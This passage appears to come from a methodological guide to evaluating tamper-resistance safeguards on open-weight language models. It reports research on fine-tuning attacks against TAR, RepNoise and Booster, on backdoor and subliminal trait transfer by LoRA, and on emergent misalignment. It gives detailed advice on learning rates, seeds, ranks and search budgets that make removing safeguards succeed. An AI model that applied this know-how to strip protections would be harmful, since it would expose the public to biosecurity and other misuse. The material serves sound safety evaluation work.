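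LoRA's success is still surprising, because 2 × 10⁻⁵ is a low learning rate for an adapter. One likely reason is that TAR never trained against LoRA, since all six attacks in its biosecurity training changed every weight. Leaving an attack out of training can matter a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues tested a different attack, which trains on harmless and hazardous text in turn. When they added a 64-step version of it to TAR's training, accuracy after the 500-step version fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Adding LoRA might help too, but they leave that to future work.

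LoRA's early updates are also small. Its matrix B begins at zero, and Thinking Machines point out that the effective learning rate rises as B grows. For a layer 4,096 units wide, with the rank of 16 and α of 32 that Tamirisa and colleagues used, a rough calculation suggests that the first AdamW step moves a typical weight only about 7% as far as full fine-tuning would at the same nominal learning rate. This could help against TAR, whose protection seems to depend on an unstable start to training. Nobody has tested whether the small early updates explain LoRA's success, but if they do, that success is better evidence about TAR than about low rank.

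### Poisoning and backdoors

In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a different situation, in which an attacker corrupts some of the data that somebody else uses for training. LoRA was less robust than full fine-tuning to untargeted poisoning, which is meant to make the model worse in general, but more robust to backdoor attacks, which teach the model to respond to a trigger.

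Their explanation concerns how training on one input affects the model's response to another. In full fine-tuning, a layer's contribution to that effect depends on how similar its two input vectors, h and h′, are:

h · h′

At the start of LoRA training, only B can change the output, and it receives each input after A has compressed it to r numbers. The corresponding quantity is

(Ah) · (Ah′)

If a trigger barely changes those r numbers, the adapter has little to learn it from. The same compression gives the adapter a simpler decision surface, to which Liang and colleagues attribute the larger loss of accuracy under untargeted poisoning. Raising the rank brings LoRA closer to full fine-tuning, so their theory predicts that it makes the model more vulnerable to backdoors and less vulnerable to untargeted poisoning. The starting size of A also matters, and with the usual starting values even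 a full-rank adapter would not match full fine-tuning exactly.

The theory assumes infinitely wide networks and compares models that differ in only one layer, so it may not predict the size of the effect in a real language model. In an attack budget, a working backdoor counts as a flip, but untargeted poisoning succeeds by making the model less accurate, and a run that does enough damage would fail the utility constraint. The poisoning result therefore doesn't support the broad conclusion that LoRA is less robust.

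### Subliminal learning across ranks

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. Feng and colleagues told a teacher model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to love cats and had it write number sequences. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those sequences and asked it to name its favourite animal. They tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter rank and for full fine-tuning, and excluded rates that made the answers incoherent.

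With 25,800 sequences, the rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned student. Feng and colleagues found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256 for all four animals they tested. Low ranks worked over a band of learning rates, while rank 256 and full fine-tuning transferred little at any learning rate. Nief and others had earlier found that intermediate ranks worked best. Feng and colleagues reproduced that pattern when they used the same learning rate for every rank, but it disappeared when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank.

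The effect of rank depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 sequences, models trained at low ranks acquired the preference, but those trained at ranks of 32 and above barely did. With 500,000, models acquired it strongly at every rank tested and with full fine-tuning. If a flip means a strong preference for cats, it takes fewer than 10,000 unique examples at the lowest ranks and between 25,800 and 500,000 with full fine-tuning. An evaluator who tried only full fine-tuning on the smaller data sets would have reported that the data was harmless.

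Repeating examples was a poor substitute for new ones. Students trained for 40 passes over 10,000 sequences saw 400,000 examples, counting repeats. At the higher adapter ranks, their preference for cats still stayed below that of students trained for two passes over 25,800 sequences, which saw only 51,600 examples. For this behaviour, the number of unique examples is therefore a much better measure of the budget than the number of examples seen.

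Feng and colleagues suspected that low rank works because it restricts the student to simple changes. To test this, they restricted high-rank adapters in another way, by penalising large weights. At rank 128 with 10,000 sequences, transfer rose from 0% without a penalty to 80% with an L1 penalty, which pushes small values to zero, and to 78% with an L2 penalty, which shrinks all values in proportion. An unpenalised rank-8 student reached 62%. The L2 penalty also concentrated the change to each matrix in little more than one of the 128 directions the adapter allowed.

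Results were similar but weaker in phantom transfer, where the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a filter removes any answer that mentions the target. For a preference for Catholicism, an L2 penalty raised transfer from 26% to 52% at rank 256, but only from 14% to 21% under full fine-tuning. Every LoRA rank produced more transfer than full fine-tuning for all three targets. These experiments make the simplicity explanation fairly convincing for LoRA, but full fine-tuning evidently differs in other ways.

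### Which differences in task could explain the results

Thinking Machines measured how well a model fits its training data and found high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning about equal, while Feng and colleagues measured a preference that the training data never displays. A student with many adjustable weights can fit the number sequences without adopting the teacher's preference for cats. A student with fewer is more likely to fit them by adopting that preference. A high-rank attack could therefore have a high in-domain rate and a low out-of-domain rate.

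The best rank probably also depends on how complex the behaviour is. Feng and colleagues tested a backdoored teacher that answered in French when a question contained a woman's name. The behaviour transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all under full fine-tuning. A favourite animal may need a change in only one or two directions, while the backdoor seems to need about three. In another test, the teacher's skill at counting letters transferred about equally at ranks 1 to 128. Each of these tests used only one teacher, so the best rank might instead reflect the rank of the teacher's own adapter.

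Liang and colleagues found that LoRA resists backdoors. The French backdoor seems to contradict this, but the two kinds of backdoor were trained differently. Liang and colleagues' poisoned data contained the trigger, so the model had to detect it. Feng and colleagues' student models were trained on number sequences with no names in them, and inherited a rule that the teacher already followed. An evaluator shouldn't apply a conclusion about rank from one kind of backdoor to the other.

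For attacks on knowledge, rank is more likely to matter by limiting how much the adapter can learn. A large body of biology text may contain more than a low-rank adapter can hold, although a model that already knows the subject needs to learn far less of it. Emergent misalignment resembles subliminal learning in that the evaluator looks for misbehaviour outside the training domain. Low ranks might therefore produce flips that full fine-tuning doesn't, but the two set-ups by Rao and colleagues aren't enough to tell whether they do.

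### Updates and noise at a fixed number of examples

Processing 1,600 examples takes 400 updates in batches of 4 but only 25 in batches of 64. Larger batches compensate by making each update more accurate, because averaging over B examples divides the variance of the gradient estimate by B.

For plain gradient descent on a simple curved loss, with the learning rate retuned at each batch size, a standard approximation is

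steps needed = S × (1 + K/B)

examples seen = S × (B + K)

where S is the number of steps the attack would need with no noise, and K measures how noisy the individual gradients are. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that S is 100 and K is 16:

| Batch size | Steps to flip | Examples seen |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 16 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 64 | 125 | 8,000 |

With batches of 64 instead of 4, the model would look four times as fragile to an evaluator who counts steps but four times as robust to one who counts examples. Enlarging the batch saves many steps and requires few extra examples when the batch is much smaller than K, but saves almost no steps when it is much larger.

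Many evaluators keep the learning rate fixed when they change the batch size. At a fixed number of examples, a larger batch then means fewer steps of about the same size, so the attack may be undertrained. The batch size in a configuration file can also differ from the effective batch size. Rao and colleagues list a batch size of 2 but describe five steps as 40 examples, which implies an effective batch size of 8. Their 6,000 examples took about 700 steps per phase, which also fits 8 far better than 2.

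### What tests of batch size have found

Dahlgren and Muhamed compared batches of 4 and 8 (integrals of 0.292 and 0.314) and concluded that their ranking of models is robust to the choice of batch size within reasonable ranges. One comparison on one model gives little support for that conclusion. It covers only a doubling of batch size, and without repeated runs we can't tell whether the gap is larger than the variation between seeds. Because the number of steps was fixed, it also doesn't show the effect of batch size at a fixed number of examples. The larger batch did slightly less damage despite the extra data, which is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts and may well be chance.

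Such a pair can be misleading, as the TAR attacks show. Two of the full fine-tuning attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated differ only in batch size. With five seeds each, each attack's best run passed 60%. In the original results, the attack with batches of 32 had failed completely while the one with batches of 64 reached about 45%, which made batch size appear to have a large effect.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reports a wider test. The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on the ordinary instructions in Alpaca, with four batch sizes and two learning rates. The last two columns give the share of answers to harmful requests that received the highest harmfulness score. That share was 0.3% before training.

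| Batch size | Approximate steps | Rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,200 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 800 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 400 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

Every run trained once on the same examples, so the comparison holds the number of examples fixed. Smaller batches led to a higher harmful share, at least for batch sizes below 64, but the effect was modest. Cutting the number of updates by a factor of eight lowered the share by about a third at the lower learning rate and a quarter at the higher one. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the share at every batch size. The training data was harmless, so the results might differ for an attack with harmful examples.

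With very little data, an intermediate batch size can be best for the attacker. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, harmfulness after training on 100 filtered Dolly samples peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20. A batch of 100 would give the attacker only one update per epoch. Very small batches may do worse because their updates are noisy, and a lower learning rate might fix this.

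Large batches also distort comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that LoRA's loss was higher than full fine-tuning's by a margin that grew with batch size, and raising the rank didn't help. They suspect this is because the product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches.

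### What to vary together and what to fix

The learning rate has to change with rank, with batch size, and between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The evaluator should choose it by the flip measure, subject to the utility constraint, not by training-task loss. For two of the four animals that Feng and colleagues tested, the learning rates with the lowest loss on unseen number sequences were too low for the preference to transfer, so choosing by loss would have hidden the effect at every rank.

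Some settings can stay fixed. α largely duplicates the learning rate, so it needs no separate search if it stays the same at every rank and the 1/r factor remains in place. The starting values of A can also stay at their defaults. The adapter should normally cover all layers. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention layers alone learned less well than adapters on the other main layers, even with as many trainable values, so leaving out the other layers could inflate the budget. An evaluator studying a hosted service should instead use whatever the service allows.

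An evaluator can usually use one modest batch size if they tune the learning rate for it and report both steps and examples. Different batch sizes are worth comparing when the data set is very small or the claim is about the number of examples.

Rank needs wider coverage than batch size. For a claim about out-of-domain behaviour, the evaluator should test a low rank, a high rank and full fine-tuning. If compute allows only one addition to a full fine-tuning test, the evaluator should add a low-rank adapter with its own learning-rate search rather than a second batch size. Full fine-tuning missed a preference that the model expressed 87% of the time when trained with a rank-1 adapter, and no batch-size test has found a gap that large.

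## How much random seeds change the result and how many runs are needed

Two attacks with the same data set, learning rate, rank and batch size can lead to opposite conclusions about the same safeguard, because training and testing both involve random choices. A single run shows only one of many possible results, and an attacker whose first run fails can try again with another seed. The number of runs needed depends on how much these random choices change the result and on what the evaluator wants to claim.

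### Sources of randomness

| Source | What differs between runs | How to isolate it | Who can redraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of examples | Which examples the attacker takes from a larger pool | Draw new samples of the same size and keep the training seed | The attacker |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch and which come last | Reshuffle one fixed set of examples | The attacker |
| Adapter initialization | The starting values of LoRA's matrix A | Change the starting values and keep the data in the same order | The attacker |
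| Sampling of answers | The words the model happens to pick | Test one attacked model several times | Anyone who uses the model |
| Training of the defence | The weights that the developer releases | Train the defence again and repeat the same attacks | The developer, until release |

Many training programs use one seed for several of these choices, as Lelle's backdoor experiment did. To separate their effects, an evaluator can give each choice its own seed. With eight runs at one data-set size, for instance, the evaluator could draw four samples of examples and train on each with two seeds. If results agree closely within each sample but differ between samples, the flip threshold depends heavily on which examples the evaluator drew.

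An evaluator can estimate an attacker's chance of success without separating the sources of randomness. A real attacker can redraw the examples, their order and the starting values all at once, and the evaluator can do the same.

A software library overrode the seeds in the original tests of TAR, so it is worth checking that changing the seed has an effect. Qi and colleagues avoided the problem by shuffling the data set before passing it to the library. A simple test is to compare the training loss over the first few steps of two runs with different seeds, since exactly equal values suggest that both runs used the same data order. Conversely, two runs with the same seed can differ slightly because processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order.

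### Random answers and random training

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of randomness in sampling answers from the effect of randomness in training. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, so any difference between models fine-tuned on the same data comes from training. At higher temperatures, the model picks at random among the likely tokens, so repeated tests of one model show how much its answers vary.

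The team fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on 14,624 harmless instructions from either Dolly or Alpaca. They repeated each combination of model and dataset with five seeds, saved the model after each of five epochs, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, so the direction of the effect was reliable.

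The size of the effect was less consistent. Five Llama models trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests at a temperature of 0.7, the largest of many ranges measured. Some of that range comes from randomness in the answers, which with 440 requests can produce a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, or a typical range of about 5 points across five tests. Still, the variation was large enough to affect conclusions. The Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team with only one fine-tuned model might have found the opposite.

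Other tests suggest that sampling answers randomly usually changes an average score by only a few points. Qi and colleagues tested the first TAR checkpoint five times on a similar set of unsafe requests and got a harmful rate of 58.3%, with a 95% interval of ±2.3 points. Rosati and colleagues compared random sampling with always choosing the most likely token after three attacks on RepNoise, and the harmfulness scores differed by at most 0.02. Changing the attack seed can change the result much more.

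### Five attack seeds against TAR and RepNoise

Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with the released model and the original team's code, hyperparameters, data and grader. Their only change was to shuffle the attack data. The original code fed in the examples in a fixed order and always chose the most likely token when the model answered, so the evaluation had no randomness. Repeating it would have produced the same score each time, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a stable defence.

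With shuffling off, the attacks reproduced the published scores. With shuffling on, the published scores fell within the range of results from five seeds per attack. But at learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, where the published scores were no higher than 0.13, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the same attack on the undefended model.

For TAR, they repeated three full fine-tuning attacks. In the published results, two of these attacks failed completely and the third partially recovered accuracy, to about 45% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. These results also lay within the range of the five new runs of each attack, but the best run of each passed 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. Measurement error can't explain the gap between the published results and the best runs, because the test has 1,273 questions and a standard error of about 1.4 percentage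 points.

So the original teams had reported results that could occur, but had treated them as properties of the safeguard. The re-tests also give a rough upper limit on how many runs an attacker needs. Each of the three attacks succeeded at least once in five runs. If all three had the same chance of success per run, a chance below about 9% would produce that pattern less than 5% of the time. At 9%, an attacker would need about 11 runs on average to succeed, and the true average is probably lower. By Qi and colleagues' estimates, five runs with batches of 64 take about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a third of what one of the long attacks by O'Brien and colleagues used.

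Stabilising an attack can be a better use of extra compute than running more seeds. The attack with a longer warm-up and a decaying learning rate recovered most of TAR's suppressed knowledge in every run, which suggests that much of the variation in the earlier attacks probably came from unstable training. An evaluator who sees a wide spread between seeds should check the loss curves and try to stabilise the attack before running dozens of repeats.

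### The seed used to train the defence

An attack seed changes what happens to a released model. A defence seed changes which model the developer releases. Rosati and colleagues tried three seeds for RepNoise and recorded these harmfulness scores after attacks:

| Attack | Seed 7 | Seed 17 | Seed 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples at 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 examples at 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
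| 10,000 examples at 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

At a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ with 1,000 examples, the table shows seed 7 resisting the attack and seed 17 failing. Elsewhere in the paper, the team report the reverse at that rate, with seed 17 resisting up to three epochs of training and seed 7 failing after one. Swapping the labels would not reconcile the two accounts, because both seeds fail in the table with 10,000 examples. In both accounts, seed 7 fails against the larger attack and seed 42, which was used for the main results, holds.

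These are almost certainly defence seeds. The team present them as evidence that their method is sensitive to its settings, alongside tests of the defence's learning rate, number of epochs and noise weighting. An attack seed would also have controlled little randomness, since the original attack kept the data in a fixed order and trained the full model, with no randomly initialised adapter.

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity as a limitation and give it as the reason for not averaging over seeds in their main results. They picked seed 42 arbitrarily. But they chose the defence's other settings by searching over learning rates, epochs and loss weightings, apparently with the seed fixed at 42, so those settings may suit that seed better than others. They also report that RepNoise's resistance is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Because they used only one defence seed,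 this result supports a claim about one protected model but is little evidence of how well another model trained with the method would resist attack.

A developer can reasonably train several protected models and release the most resistant one, because attackers will only see that one. Its score will be partly luck, so the developer should test it again with new attack seeds. A researcher who claims that a method works needs to train models with several defence seeds and attack each model several times. The tests by Qi and colleagues address claims about a single released model. The released RepNoise model had done well in its developers' tests but failed with some of the attack seeds in these tests.

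### Two seeds across twelve models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used two seeds to test 12 open models for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Each run trained a rank-32 adapter for one pass through the data, which took 43 steps at a batch size of 128. The models completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion for alignment from 0 to 10. A model counted as misaligned on a given seed if its insecure version scored significantly lower than its secure version (p < 0.05).

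The table gives the difference in points for the five models with a significant result on at least one seed:

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |

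Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 models for emergent misalignment using seeds 100 and 200, though Llama-3.1-8B has no result for seed 200. Of the other 11 models, two were misaligned on both seeds, three on seed 200 only, and six on neither. With seed 100 alone, the study would have reported emergent misalignment in 2 of 12 models, compared with 5 of 11 with seed 200 alone.

Measurement noise may explain why three models had mixed results across the two seeds. Llama-3.1-70B only narrowly missed significance on seed 100. For all three models, the gap between seeds was only about 0.7 to 1.8 standard errors, if we estimate the standard errors roughly from the p-values and assume they were similar on both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest gap, 1.36 points, but it counts as consistent because its effect was large on both seeds.

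Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was classed as unaffected, provides better evidence that the seed mattered. Fine-tuning on insecure code rather than secure code lowered its score by 0.33 points with one seed (p = 0.057) and raised it by 0.37 with the other (p = 0.038). These results are about 2.8 standard errors apart. A significance test on completions compares two particular fine-tuned models and doesn't account for the possibility that a pair trained with another seed would differ in the opposite direction. To test the effect of insecure code itself, the evaluator has to treat each pair of training runs as one observation, so two seeds provide only two observations.

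All five models in the table had the larger effect with seed 200. If each seed gave every model the same order of examples, seed 200's order may have been unusually harmful, and the models would not be independent tests of how much seeds matter. It could also be a coincidence, since all five models would have the larger effect with the same seed by chance one time in 16.

The seed can also change the budget. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints during training and recorded the last "safe" one for each misaligned run. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 (about 3,072 examples) on seed 100, when the model had learned 97% of the insecure-coding task, and step 12 (about 1,536 examples) on seed 200, when it had learned 75%. A developer who stopped the second run at step 24 because that was safe in the first would have trained for twice the safe number of steps. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe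 checkpoint was step 8 (1,024 examples) on both seeds.

Those figures are coarse. The paper describes a checkpoint every five steps, but the last safe steps for misalignment are all multiples of four. Whether the interval is four or five steps, it covers more than 500 examples, so smaller differences between seeds would not show up.

"Safe" here also means only that the test found no significant difference between the insecure and secure versions. Several of the instruction-tuned models have standard errors of around 0.25 points, so the test would miss a true difference of half a point about half the time. Hostile system prompts exposed some misalignment that the standard test had missed. Under three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code.

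The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, added little randomness. When it graded 100 completions three times each, 94 got the same score every time. But GPT-4.1-mini's scores differed from Haiku's by 2.27 points on average. Running more seeds won't reveal such a difference, so the evaluator has to check for it with a second grader.

### How many runs a claim needs

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is

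1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If an attack works 30% of the time, a single run will fail 70% of the time. The probability that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so five seeds are a sensible minimum for catching attacks that work fairly often.

They are poor evidence that an attack doesn't work. If all *k* runs fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the attack's chance of success is

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

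This is the success rate at which *k* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time.

| Runs, all of them failures | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

After five failures in five runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is still 45%. It takes 59 straight failures to bring that bound below 5%. An attacker who holds the weights can retry at will, and with a 5% chance per attempt, twenty attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success.

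Few evaluators can afford 59 runs of every attack they test. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on their Alpaca data and $37.95 on Dolly, and they compared several seeds only on the cheaper data set. At those prices, 59 runs would cost about $1,030 or $2,240. An evaluator testing a claim of resistance can save money by stopping at the first success, which already refutes the claim. If the true success rate is 30%, that takes 3.3 runs on average, so only safeguards that resist every attempt need the full 59. Stopping at a success tends to make the share of successful runs overstate the true success rate, so it is better to fix the number of runs in advance when estimating that rate.

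The formulas assume independent runs. Fifty-nine checkpoints from one run don't count as 59 runs, and neither do 59 test prompts. If all 59 runs reshuffle the same set of examples, the result applies only to that set. The bound also applies only to the attack configuration tested, so 59 failures at a learning rate that is too low don't bound the attack's success rate at a better one.

When the result is an average score, the evaluator has to divide effort between training more models and testing each model more often. If training adds a variance of σ²ₜ to the score and random answers add σ²ₐ per test, the variance of the average over *n* models, each tested *m* times, is

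(σ²ₜ + σ²ₐ / *m*) / *n*

Suppose, hypothetically, that the standard deviation of scores is 0.10 between training runs and 0.02 between repeated tests of the same model. Testing one model ten times leaves a standard error of 0.10, because repeated tests can't average out the effect of an unusual training run. Testing ten separately trained models once each reduces it to about 0.03.

### When to report the median, the spread or the worst case

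If the attacker has the model's weights, the evaluator should report the worst case, meaning the most harmful result across runs. Qi and colleagues recommend this because the defender can't control which seeds an attacker uses. The evaluator should also report the number of runs, because the worst case tends to be more harmful when there are more of them. On average, the most harmful of five runs falls at the 83rd percentile of possible outcomes, and the most harmful of 59 falls at the 98th. Two models' worst cases are therefore comparable only if the evaluator used the same number of runs for both.

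A careless user doesn't retry until the safeguard breaks, so the median and the share of runs that flip better describe the risk from careless use. The share also suits a customer of a hosted service who may get only a few attempts. Fraser and colleagues ran into this kind of limit when OpenAI flagged their account for "Political Campaigning", apparently because of ten questions in the safety test, and they had to drop those questions to continue.

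An evaluator who compares models by their medians needs at least six runs per model to get a 95% confidence interval for each median without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. With six runs, the interval from the lowest result to the highest contains the true median 97% of the time, compared with 94% for five runs. Even with six runs, the interval may be too wide to be useful.

Even if results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value estimated from five runs, and attack results often don't follow one. After the largest attack, the three RepNoise models scored 0.11, 0.75 and 0.77, so none was close to the average of 0.54. With ten or fewer runs, the evaluator can report every result so that readers can see whether the scores vary around a middle value or split into successes and failures.

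Extra runs are most useful where seeds disagree. If three runs at 25 examples all fail clearly and three at 400 all flip, a fourth at either count will probably add little to an estimate of the median flip threshold, so the evaluator can use the remaining runs on the counts in between. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider a similar trade-off between single runs on five models and five runs on one. Single runs can show that an effect appears in several models, but they are a weak basis for ranking those models because the order may change with the next seed.

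## Searching for the strongest attack within a fixed budget

An evaluator who attacks every model with the same settings partly measures how well those settings suit each model. For example, in the revised TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues attacked several protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same list of 500-step attacks. The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology questions after four of these attacks. RMU and LLMU are earlier methods for unlearning dangerous knowledge. Random guessing would give 25%, and the unprotected model scores 70.5%.

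| Attack | RMU | LLMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, AdamW, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 65% | 63% | 25% |
| All weights, SGD with momentum, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 70% | 27% | 24% |
| All weights, AdamW, 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 66% | 65% | 60% |
| LoRA, AdamW, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 70% | 71% | 68% |

An evaluator who ran only the SGD attack would conclude that LLMU is about as resistant as TAR. With AdamW at the same learning rate, TAR looks far better than the older LLMU and RMU, and with LoRA all three fail. The SGD attack completely undid RMU, so evaluators can't dismiss it as too weak, even though its learning rate looks low for SGD.

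The usual remedy is to search for the best configuration for each model separately, with the same number of trials for every model. That number becomes part of the attack budget. Suppose an attack works only at learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, a narrow window like the one found for RepNoise. This window covers about 7% of the range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ on a logarithmic scale. Ten random trials on that scale would hit the window at least once 54% of the time, and 40 trials would do so 95% of the time. Two evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about this model only because one ran more trials.

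### The TamperBench protocol

Hossain and colleagues applied this remedy to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences, using nine attacks. Two attacks fine-tune on harmless text and two on harmful questions and answers. In each pair, one attack updates all the weights and the other uses LoRA. A fifth fine-tunes on a French translation of the harmful data. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which wraps each harmful example in a jailbreak prompt. The ninth, an embedding attack, leaves the weights unchanged and optimises artificial inputs while the model is running.

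For each pairing of a model with one of the eight fine-tuning attacks, the protocol has five steps:

1. Optuna, a program for tuning hyperparameters, picks a configuration.
2. The evaluator trains a fresh copy of the model with it.
3. The evaluator measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general ability with MMLU-Pro.
4. Optuna uses the scores so far to pick the next configuration, favouring settings like those that have worked well. This is called Bayesian optimization. The cycle repeats until there have been 40 trials.
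5. The evaluator discards every trial that fails the utility constraint and reports the most harmful one left.

The search covered these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, sampled on a logarithmic scale |
| Maximum steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Schedule | Constant or cosine |
| Prompt format | Three chat templates |
| LoRA rank | 8, 16, 32 or 64, with α at twice the rank |
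| Batch size | 16 per processor |
| Optimizer | AdamW |

Every fine-tuning attack used 1,350 examples. One pass through them takes 85 steps in batches of 16, so the longer runs must have repeated the data, about 12 times for 1,024 steps. (The published settings also specify one epoch, but a step limit normally overrides the epoch count in the kind of trainer the team used.) If the search tried each run length equally often, 40 trials would total about 13,300 steps and 213,000 examples, counting repeats. An attacker short of data could run the whole search on the same 1,350 examples, but it would take about 158 times as much compute as a single pass.

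Optuna optimized for harmfulness alone, and the utility constraint applied only after the search. The search could therefore use many of its 40 trials on settings that ruin the model, especially high learning rates, only for those trials to be discarded. Counting these settings as failures during the search would probably yield stronger usable attacks with the same number of trials.

Hossain and colleagues did not search over configurations of the embedding attack because one run takes about seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. They found the attack's effects comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the comparison isn't quite fair, since the embedding attack used one published configuration and roughly a fifth of the compute of a 40-trial search.

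### What the searches found

For every one of the 21 models, the most harmful attack scored above 0.74. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. Averaged over all 21 models, the six harmful fine-tuning attacks came out close together:

| Attack | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Harmful data, all weights | 0.82 |
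| Harmful data, LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Harmful data in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | 0.76 |

The competing-objectives attack, which puts the model's tendency to refuse in conflict with another instruction, was the strongest on 14 of the 21 models, but its lead over ordinary harmful fine-tuning was small. An evaluator who could run only one of these searches would get a nearly as strong attack on average from plain LoRA, although the gap could be much larger on a particular defended model.

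The worst-case score for each model is the highest from eight 40-trial searches and one embedding run, a total of 321 trials. A lower score from repeating only one of those searches doesn't necessarily contradict the published result.

### How the budget decides a defence's verdict

Developers of defences can search too. Hossain and colleagues first tested seven defences with the settings from their original papers, while the attacks had 40 trials each. To make the comparison more even, they then tuned two of the defences, Booster and TAR-V. TAR-V is a simplified version of TAR that simulates a one-step attack instead of a 64-step one, so its results don't carry over to TAR itself.

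They tuned the defence against a deliberately weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They ran 40 trials on the undefended model to find the strongest version of this attack, then fixed that version and ran 30 trials to find the defence settings that best resisted it. Finally, they searched again for the strongest weakened attack and the strongest full-strength attack on the defended model.

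Under the weakened attack, tuning cut Booster's score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. It cut TAR-V's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82, with or without tuning.

The second attack search makes the 0.07 more believable. Tuning a defence over 30 attempts against one fixed attack may produce settings that defeat only that attack. Here the attacker had another 40 trials to get around the tuned defence and still failed.

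Either score would be misleading without its budget, because the two attacks differ so much in size. In batches of 16, a run of 64 steps covers 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. The longest full-strength runs cover 16,384 examples, all harmful. A tuned Booster might therefore help a provider whose customers slip a few harmful examples into ordinary data, at least on Qwen3-8B, but it gives no meaningful protection against someone who has the weights and a harmful data set.

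### Why the best of 40 scores is too high

The trial with the highest score is usually both a strong attack and a lucky one. If all the configurations are equally good and the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of *k* scores exceeds the true value on average by

*m*ₖ × σ

where *m*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.16 for 40. With an illustrative noise of 0.03, the best of 40 trials therefore comes out about 0.065 too high. For the best of 321 trials, the excess is nearly 0.09.

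The bias shrinks when some configurations really are better than others, because then the winner owes more to its settings and less to luck. If the true scores also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, the expected excess is

*m*ₖ × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

When the spread in true attack strength (τ) is 0.10 and the noise (σ) is still 0.03, the highest score among 40 attacks is only about 0.019 above that attack's true strength. The overestimate is largest when a long search covers nearly identical attacks.

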